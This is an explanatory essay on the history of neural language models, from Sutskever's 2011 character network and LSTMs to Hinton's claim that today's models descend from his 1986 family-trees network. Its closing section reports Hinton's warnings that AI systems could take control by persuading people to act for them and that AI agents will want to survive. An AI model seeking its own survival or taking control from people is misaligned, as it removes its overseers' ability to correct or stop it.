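The three main datasets were Wikipedia articles without their formatting codes, *New York Times* articles, and papers from two machine-learning publications. Each contained about 100 megabytes of text, with the last 10 million characters kept for testing. Training took about five days per dataset on eight graphics processors (GPUs) and used only 160 large steps, each with up to 150 rounds of conjugate gradient. For each step, the computers calculated the slope of the error on 48,000 sequences of 250 characters and its curvature on 2,400 of them. The error excluded predictions for the first 50 characters of each sequence, where the network had too little context.

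One rival was the sequence memoizer, a statistical model that works like an n-gram model with no limit on length. It combines predictions based on longer and shorter matches to the preceding text. The other was PAQ, a compression program that mixes the predictions of many models, some of them based on words. Sutskever and colleagues turned off PAQ's built-in English dictionary, which they considered an unfair advantage.

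| Bits per character | Memoizer | PAQ | Multiplicative network | Multiplicative network, about 1 GB of text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 1.66 | 1.51 | 1.60 | 1.55 |
| *New York Times* | 1.49 | 1.38 | 1.48 | 1.47 |
| Machine-learning papers | 1.33 | 1.22 | 1.31 | – |

The network beat the memoizer, the best single model until then, on all three datasets. Sutskever and colleagues call the improvement significant, but it was under 4% on Wikipedia and under 1% on the *New York Times*. PAQ beat the network by about 0.1 bits on every dataset, more than the network's lead over the memoizer.

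Training on ten times as much text helped only a little. The network trained on the larger Wikipedia collection scored 1.54 on its training text and 1.55 on the test, so there was almost no overfitting for more text to reduce. It probably needed more units to do much better.

The network had a larger advantage over the memoizer in a second test. Sutskever and colleagues took 500 passages of 11 words from *Anna Karenina* and scrambled the middle seven words of each. Both models, trained on Wikipedia, gave a probability to each of the 5,040 possible orders. The network ranked the original order first in 34% of cases and the memoizer in 27%. Word order depends on relations between whole words, so this task tests the use of long contexts better than predicting the average character, which often requires only the letters just before it. The researchers could not adapt PAQ for this test.

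### Generating text

To generate text, the computer feeds the network some opening characters. It then draws the next character at random according to the network's probabilities, so a letter with a probability of 0.001 comes up about once in a thousand draws. It feeds the chosen character back in as if it had come from a real text, and repeats the process for as long as required. The network's calculations involve no chance, so the same opening can lead to different text only because of the random draws.

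The best-known sample begins with the prompt "The meaning of life is", which the Wikipedia network continued with "the tradition of the ancient human reproduction". The rest of the sentence makes little sense. Sutskever and colleagues say they ran the network fewer than ten times and chose the most intriguing result. When Sutskever demonstrated a network with 2,000 units to University of Toronto Magazine, the reporter found its prose gibberish, though with mostly accurate grammar and punctuation.

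The network had little trouble with spelling. Apart from names, its samples contain very few non-words, and those few are plausible, such as "cryptoliation" and "homosomalist". It was less reliable with longer patterns. Sutskever and colleagues gave it the list "England, Spain, France, Germany," and report that it correctly continued with more places. Three of their four examples include places, among them Massachusetts and Uganda, but the other continues with "cars, and direct schools".

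### Brackets and an invented verb

The better evidence of memory is that the network often closed a bracket or quotation mark it had opened 30 characters earlier. An n-gram model would need sequences of 31 characters to do this by matching exact strings, and most sequences of that length never occur twice.

Sutskever and colleagues tested whether an opening bracket changed how the network continued a citation. They used the name "ABC", which no author in the machine-learning papers had. After "(ABC et al", the network produced continuations such as "., 2003)", which closed the bracket after the year. After "ABC et al", it produced ". (2003b)", which put the year in its own brackets. They found that the opening bracket made no difference to the memoizer or PAQ. They call the network's behaviour extremely robust, but print only two continuations of each prompt and give no success rate.

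Hinton tried other prompts in his lectures, using a network from a different training run. According to Hinton (2013), in *Recurrent neural networks*, it was trained for a month on one GPU board, using five million strings of 100 characters from Wikipedia. He invented a verb, "thrunge". After "Sheila thrunge" the most frequent next character was "s", and after "People thrunge" it was a space, as English grammar requires. Both prompts end in the same eight characters, counting the space, so the difference must come from the subject of the sentence. When he capitalised the word and put it in a list of names, the network's first attempt was "Thrungelini del Rey".

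He also found that the network could keep a limited count of open brackets. It was very unlikely to produce a closing bracket with none open, but quite likely to produce one within about 20 characters with one open, and sooner with two. A third open bracket made no further difference. But a sample in the same slides has a closing bracket with no opening one. The invented verb is a well-designed test, but it is only one verb with two subjects, and Hinton found it very hard to determine what form the network's knowledge of grammar took.

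### LSTM networks and the sentiment unit

Hessian-free optimisation soon turned out to be unnecessary. In *On the importance of initialization and momentum in deep learning* (2013), Sutskever, Martens and colleagues came close to the earlier results on tasks with long gaps using a simpler method. They chose the random starting weights carefully and used momentum, which carries part of each weight change over into the next. Sutskever later told Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company NVIDIA, that Martens's Hessian-free method was important because it proved that researchers could train deep networks at all (transcribed in *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever*, 2023).

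LSTM networks also replaced the multiplicative recurrent network. Graves (2013), in *Generating Sequences With Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained one with 21.3 million weights on Wikipedia and got 1.67 bits per character, or 1.33 if he let the weights keep adapting during the test. Neither figure is comparable with the 1.60 that Sutskever and colleagues got in 2011, because Graves left in the formatting codes and foreign scripts that they had removed, and their network did not adapt during its test. His network could produce nested formatting codes and whole articles with headings in a plausible order, though the sentences still made no sense. He thought it futile to expect meaningful language from a machine with no experience of the world it describes.

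Graves also compared networks that predict characters with networks that predict words, using the same collection of newspaper text. His best character network had a perplexity of 122 per word, against 117 for his best word network, so predicting characters was only slightly less accurate.

*Multiplicative LSTM for Sequence Modelling* (Krause, Murray and colleagues, 2017) lists results that allow a fairer comparison with the 2011 design. On Wikipedia text reduced to 26 letters and spaces, a multiplicative recurrent network had scored 1.54 bits per character and an LSTM network 1.43. Krause and colleagues suggest that the 2011 design could not easily carry information past its complicated transformations. They combined the two designs, letting each character determine the transformation but keeping the memory cells and gates, and the combined network scored 1.40. On Wikipedia text with its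 formatting, it also recovered faster than an ordinary LSTM network after a character it had predicted badly.

Sutskever returned to this line of work at OpenAI. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (2017), Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever trained a multiplicative LSTM with 4,096 units on 82 million Amazon reviews. It predicted one byte at a time, which in English text is almost always one character, and reached 1.12 bits per byte after a month of training on four GPUs.

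Radford and colleagues' main discovery was a single unit that tracked whether a review was favourable, although the network was trained without labels showing which reviews were favourable. On film reviews from another website, this unit alone classified 92.3% correctly, against 92.9% for all 4,096 units together. When they held the unit at a high value, the network generated favourable reviews, and at a low value it generated mostly unfavourable ones. The full network was less useful outside its training material, and on reviews of local businesses it did slightly worse than a simple classifier based on counts of short word sequences.

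In the conversation with Huang, Sutskever called this work the precursor to GPT-1, OpenAI's first large language model based on the transformer. He said OpenAI adopted the transformer as soon as it appeared. A recurrent network must process characters in order, even in training, when the whole text is available. A transformer can process all the positions in a training text at once, which makes much better use of many processors.

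Sutskever and colleagues ended their 2011 paper by imagining networks with "millions of units and billions of connections" and suggesting that "brute force alone" might then be enough for better results. Radford and colleagues' later network had about 82 million weights, 17 times as many as the 2011 network. Language models reached billions of connections soon afterwards and improved greatly, but they were transformers, and most predicted pieces of words instead of single characters.

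## How does Hinton connect the family-trees network to today's models, and is he right?

Hinton traces today's large language models to his family-trees network, which he says already worked in the same basic way. He taught a version of this history in a 2012 online course. In the abstract of a 2023 keynote to language researchers, *Two Paths to Intelligence*, he called it a "forty year history of neural net language models", and he has told it often since.

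### The account from 2012 to 2026

In the 2012 course, Hinton opened the lecture on predicting words with the family trees. In the slides, he and his colleagues call them "a relational learning task" and suggest training a network on millions of facts from a database to find the improbable ones, which are likely to be errors. Hinton covered Bengio's network next and said it was very similar to the family-trees network, but much bigger and applied to a real problem. He then presented Mnih and Hinton's tree as a way to avoid the huge softmax, and covered the character network in a later lecture.

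In the slides, Hinton also returns to the two theories in his 1986 paper, one defining a concept by its features and the other by its relationships to other concepts. He writes that "both sides are wrong" because a network can use features to store the relationships. It can then "intuit" an answer without an explicit chain of reasoning.

At the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas in 2024, Hinton said he had introduced the little model of 1985 "as a theory of how people learn what words mean", not as language technology (Buntz 2024, *Why the godfather of AI says skeptics are underestimating AI's abilities*). (He dates the network to 1985, though the papers came out in 1986.) He concluded that large language models are the best available model of how people understand language. The 1986 paper supports his account of the original purpose, since it starts from theories of concepts rather than a practical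 problem with text. Hinton also said the network had about 1,000 weights, but its layer sizes imply only 576 connections.

The abstract of Hinton's June 2025 lecture in Bristol calls large language models "descendants of this tiny model" (University of Bristol, *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture*, 2025). It stresses that the family-trees network stored no sentences yet could complete some it had never seen. That is true, but the evidence is only seven right answers out of eight.

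The interview with Tom Mitchell, *Five Decades of Neural Networks with Geoffrey Hinton* (2026), came out on 22 February as an episode of a podcast series from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab. In it, Hinton recalls a referee telling him that *Nature* had published the back-propagation paper because of the family trees. He then discusses speech recognition in 2009 and image recognition in 2012. He returns to language only when he discusses the translation networks that Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio built in Montreal around 2014. Those networks used attention, and he calls them a precursor of the transformer. He names none of the papers of 2007–2011, and he tells Mitchell that in 2012 his own group did not really expect neural networks to succeed at language.

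Hinton was more hopeful in his lectures from that year. He described Tomas Mikolov's recurrent networks, which predict words, as the best language models of the time, and thought it would be very hard for other methods to catch up as data sets grew. The two statements are compatible, because better word prediction is a narrower goal than translating or holding a conversation.

Hinton mentions the 2011 paper in an undated podcast interview, Sana's *Geoffrey Hinton*, while talking about Sutskever, who always insisted that a bigger network would work better. Hinton had thought this "a bit of a copout" but now says Sutskever was basically right. When the interviewer asks how language models work, however, Hinton goes straight from his own network to Bengio's. He says they were about ten years apart, but Bengio's first version came 14 years after Hinton's 1986 network.

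### Comparing the steps

In Hinton's description, a language model turns each symbol in the context into a feature vector. These vectors interact to predict the features of the next symbol, which the model uses to predict the symbol itself. Back-propagation then adjusts both the vectors and the way they interact.

| | Family-trees network | Log-bilinear model | Character model | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
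| Vector for each symbol | 6 numbers per person or relationship | 100 numbers per word | None for words; each character has weights that change the hidden state | Often thousands of numbers per word or piece of a word |
| Interaction | One hidden layer of 12 units | Weighted sum | Each character transforms the hidden state | Many layers with attention |
| Features of the next symbol | 6 units | A predicted vector, r̂ | No separate step; the hidden state gives the scores | The last layer's vector |
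| Output | 24 separate units | Softmax over words | Softmax over 86 characters | Softmax over words and pieces of words |
| Aim of training | Lower squared error | Higher log probability | Higher log probability | Higher log probability |

All four use back-propagation to find the slopes, although the character model adds Hessian-free optimisation.

The log-bilinear model matches the third step most literally. Mnih and Hinton compare the predicted vector with the candidates' vectors, which come from the same table as the context words' vectors. In the family-trees network, the features of the answer had their own weights. These features are useful only if they resemble those of the input person, according to the slides, but the design did not force this resemblance. Large transformers with separate tables for reading and predicting don't force it either.

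The log-bilinear model is the weakest of the four on the second step. It only adds up the contributions of the context words, so "bank" contributes the same thing after "river" as after "savings". The 1986 network combined its two inputs in a hidden layer of non-linear units, which makes it more like a transformer in this respect than the 2007 model.

The character model fits the description less well because no word has a vector of its own. The network has to build its representation of "dog" from the letters, in a single hidden state that also holds all its other information about the text. In the Sana interview, Hinton contrasts two ways of using vectors. The recurrent translation networks of about 2014 gathered a whole sentence into one big "thought vector". He now favours giving every symbol its own vector, which many layers then enrich. The character network fits the thought-vector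 approach, which may be why he leaves it out of most of his talks.

A transformer works in the second way. In the phrase "river bank", for example, the network updates the vector for "bank" by computing a query vector from "bank" and a key vector from each word so far, then taking the dot product of the query with each key. If the results, after scaling, are 2 for "river" and 1 for "bank", the softmax turns them into weights of 0.73 and 0.27. The network also computes a value vector from each word and adds 0.73 times the value for "river" and 0.27 times the value for "bank" to the current vector for "bank". In "savings bank", the sum would be different. A small network then processes the vector for each position, and the next layer repeats the procedure with the updated vectors.

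Neither the family-trees network nor the models in the three Toronto papers had attention or a stack of layers that refined each word's meaning in context. Hinton tells Mitchell that the extra layers allow today's models to resolve ambiguous words, a problem he had raised in 1986 using the word "bank". The character network performed many steps in a row, but each step took in a new character.

They also lacked scale. The log-bilinear model with five context words had about 1.9 million adjustable numbers and the character model had 4.9 million, while large language models have billions or trillions. In Hinton's summary of the years after 1986, his group thought it had solved everything, but it still needed more data and computing power.

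### Likeness and descent

There is good evidence that later work on learned word vectors derives from Hinton's 1986 paper rather than merely resembling it. Bengio and colleagues credited the paper with the idea, Mnih and Hinton took up Bengio's model, and the word2vec papers cite both groups. *Word Embeddings*, a 2019 survey, gives much the same history. It places Mnih and Hinton's learned tree between Morin and Bengio's WordNet tree and Mikolov's work, and credits Ronan Collobert and Jason Weston, in 2008, with the first model designed only to learn word vectors. This independent history thus gives the Toronto word models a place that Hinton's recent talks don't.

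The character network has other ancestors, including Jeffrey Elman's recurrent network of 1990, which read simple sentences one word at a time and learned to predict the next word. Its hidden states came to separate nouns from verbs. Mikolov's networks later combined this kind of recurrence with learned word vectors at a large scale.

Neural networks had also predicted characters before 2011. In *Predictive Coding with Neural Nets*, Schmidhuber and Heil (1994) trained a network to estimate the probability of each possible next character from a fixed number of preceding ones. They used its predictions to compress short German newspaper articles, and beat the Lempel-Ziv methods behind programs such as gzip. Matt Mahoney followed their approach in *Fast Text Compression with Neural Networks* and later created PAQ, the compression program that beat the Toronto network in 2011.

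Schmidhuber (2019) gives a rival history in *Deep Learning: Our Miraculous Year 1990-1991*, which he has updated several times since. He says his group had an "excellent neural probabilistic text model" in 1995, five years before Bengio's first version. Unlike the family-trees network, it assigned probabilities to the next character, which makes it a language model in the usual sense.

He also claims to have published a kind of transformer in 1991. In that design, one network sets the rapidly changing "fast weights" of another. The mathematical connection is real. Without the softmax, attention adds up the value vectors vᵢ of the earlier words, each multiplied by the dot product of its key kᵢ and the current query q:

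Σ vᵢ(kᵢ · q) = (Σ vᵢkᵢᵀ) q

The right-hand side describes a temporary weight matrix. For each word, the network multiplies every number in vᵢ by every number in kᵢ and adds the products to this matrix. It then applies the matrix to the query. But showing that one idea came from the other, rather than just resembling it, would take the same kind of supporting evidence that Hinton's claim needs. Hinton told Mitchell that he had used fast weights in 1973, then joked that Schmidhuber invented them in the 1990s.

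Other complaints concern credit for neural networks in general. After Hinton shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, Fortune (2024) reported that Schmidhuber and other critics thought the award overlooked earlier work by Paul Werbos and Shun-ichi Amari. Schmidhuber later called it "a Nobel Prize for plagiarism" in a mailing-list thread, *IAIFI Research Panel* (2025). Hinton readily says that several groups invented back-propagation and that his own contribution was to show it could learn useful representations.

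How much of his history is accurate therefore depends on the wording. In the Sana interview, he says he thinks he made the first neural language model with embeddings and back-propagation. That claim is doubtful because the network did not model probabilities. His biography on the University of Bristol page describes him as the first to use back-propagation to learn word embeddings, a narrower claim that is easier to defend. Calling today's models "descendants" of the network is fair with respect to how they represent words, but misleading if it suggests that attention came from the same source.

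### Rules that are usually true

Researchers who wrote rule-learning programs had a different objection, which was that they could solve the family trees too. The slides by Hinton and colleagues give an example of the kind of rule such a program has to find:

(x has-mother y) and (y has-husband z) implies (x has-father z)

Ross Quinlan's program FOIL, for instance, learned such rules from Hinton's own family trees in 1990. Hinton accepts the point, but he argued in 2012 that finding such rules means searching a very large set of separate possibilities, whereas a network adjusts its weights gradually. In the interview with Mitchell, he replied that a network is also "perfectly happy if the rules are just usually true", because it weighs up all the evidence, and that this is much harder to do in logic.

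The rule above is a good example because it fails for anyone with a stepfather. But Hinton's two trees contain no stepfathers, and every rule in them holds without exception, so the experiment could not show the advantage he claims. Ordinary text is a better test because most of its regularities have exceptions, and the word and character models learned from it directly.

### Does prediction require understanding?

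In 2012 Hinton was cautious about treating prediction as proof of understanding. He wrote in his slides on speech recognition that "words can be predicted quite well without full understanding". In the lecture on the character network, he warned students not to read too much into its output. He then showed its best completion of "The meaning of life is" and suggested that the network was beginning to understand something about the meaning of life, but added that this was "probably just wild over-interpretation". He was joking about one hand-picked sentence, but he did doubt that the network understood. He recalls in the Sana interview that his group "could never quite believe that it understood anything", although it looked as though it did.

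Hinton now holds that prediction at a high enough level requires understanding. Old-fashioned autocomplete proposes "chips" after "fish and" because it has stored those words together many times. At Ai4, he said that large language models convert words to features, let the features interact and predict the features of the next word. Buntz quotes him as saying "that is understanding". He also argues that if the text so far is a question, the next word is the first word of the answer, and a model can't reliably predict that word without understanding the question.

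Hinton's favourite example is the question of why a compost heap is like an atom bomb. GPT-4's answer was that their scales of energy and time are very different, but that both involve a chain reaction, since a heap produces heat faster as it gets hotter and a bomb produces neutrons faster as their number grows. Hinton thinks a model finds such analogies because storing the shared structure once takes up less room in its weights. The family-trees network did something similar on a tiny scale when it gave matching English and Italian people nearly the same features.

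Taken literally, though, his definition of understanding is far too broad. The log-bilinear model also converts words to features and combines them to predict the next word's features, and so does the 1986 family-trees network. If understanding comes in degrees, as his remarks about extra layers imply, then describing a model's mechanism can't settle how much understanding it has. That depends on what the model can do, so the arguments from questions and analogies are stronger than the definition.

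The linguist Noam Chomsky objects to the comparison with people because, in Buntz's summary, human language learning depends on innate structures and capacities that AI systems lack. A common argument for innate structure is that children learn to speak from relatively little language. Hinton says today's models train on about a trillion examples, far more than any child hears.

In the Sana interview, Hinton replies that large networks with random starting weights have now learned complicated things from data alone, so the idea that nobody could learn language unless most of it was already wired in is "clearly nonsense". He agrees that the brain has a lot of innate structure, but says it doesn't need any for things that are easily learned. He also expects models that can see and handle objects to need less language, which might account for part of the difference from children.

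This is a good answer to the claim that language is impossible to learn without innate grammar. It doesn't show that people learn language the way the models do, since two systems can acquire similar abilities in different ways. At Ai4, Hinton supported the comparison by saying that symbolic researchers "could never make it work". Their failure removes a competing explanation, but large language models could be the best model available and still be a poor guide to the brain.

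Hinton treats the models' mistakes as another way they resemble people. When a model invents facts, he compares it to John Dean, who testified about Watergate without knowing that there were tapes. In Hinton's telling, Dean sincerely described meetings that never happened. People rebuild memories instead of retrieving them, and Hinton thinks the models do the same. Because people also make things up, the comparison answers critics who say that a system that does so can't understand anything. It is only weak evidence that the underlying processes are alike.

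### The link to his warnings

Hinton's view of understanding matters to his warnings about AI because it rules out a common reason for dismissing them, that language models only stitch together pieces of stored text. He argues that if the models understand language as people do, they can come to understand it better than people. At Ai4, Buntz reports, Hinton said that AI systems will have little trouble taking control once they surpass people. He told Mitchell that such systems would not need to fire guns or pull switches, because they could persuade people to act for them.

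The rest of his case has little to do with the family trees. Identical copies of a digital network can learn from different data and then combine what they learned. By his estimate, copies with a trillion weights exchange about a trillion bits each time, compared with perhaps 100 bits in a spoken sentence. Much of what the copies send may be redundant. He added in a speech in Shanghai in July 2025 that AI agents will want to survive as well as to achieve the goals people give them (reported by Jin and Qian, 2025, in *'AI Godfather' Geoffrey Hinton Warns About AI Takeover Risks at WAIC*). Both arguments would apply even if large language models understood language in a completely different way from people.
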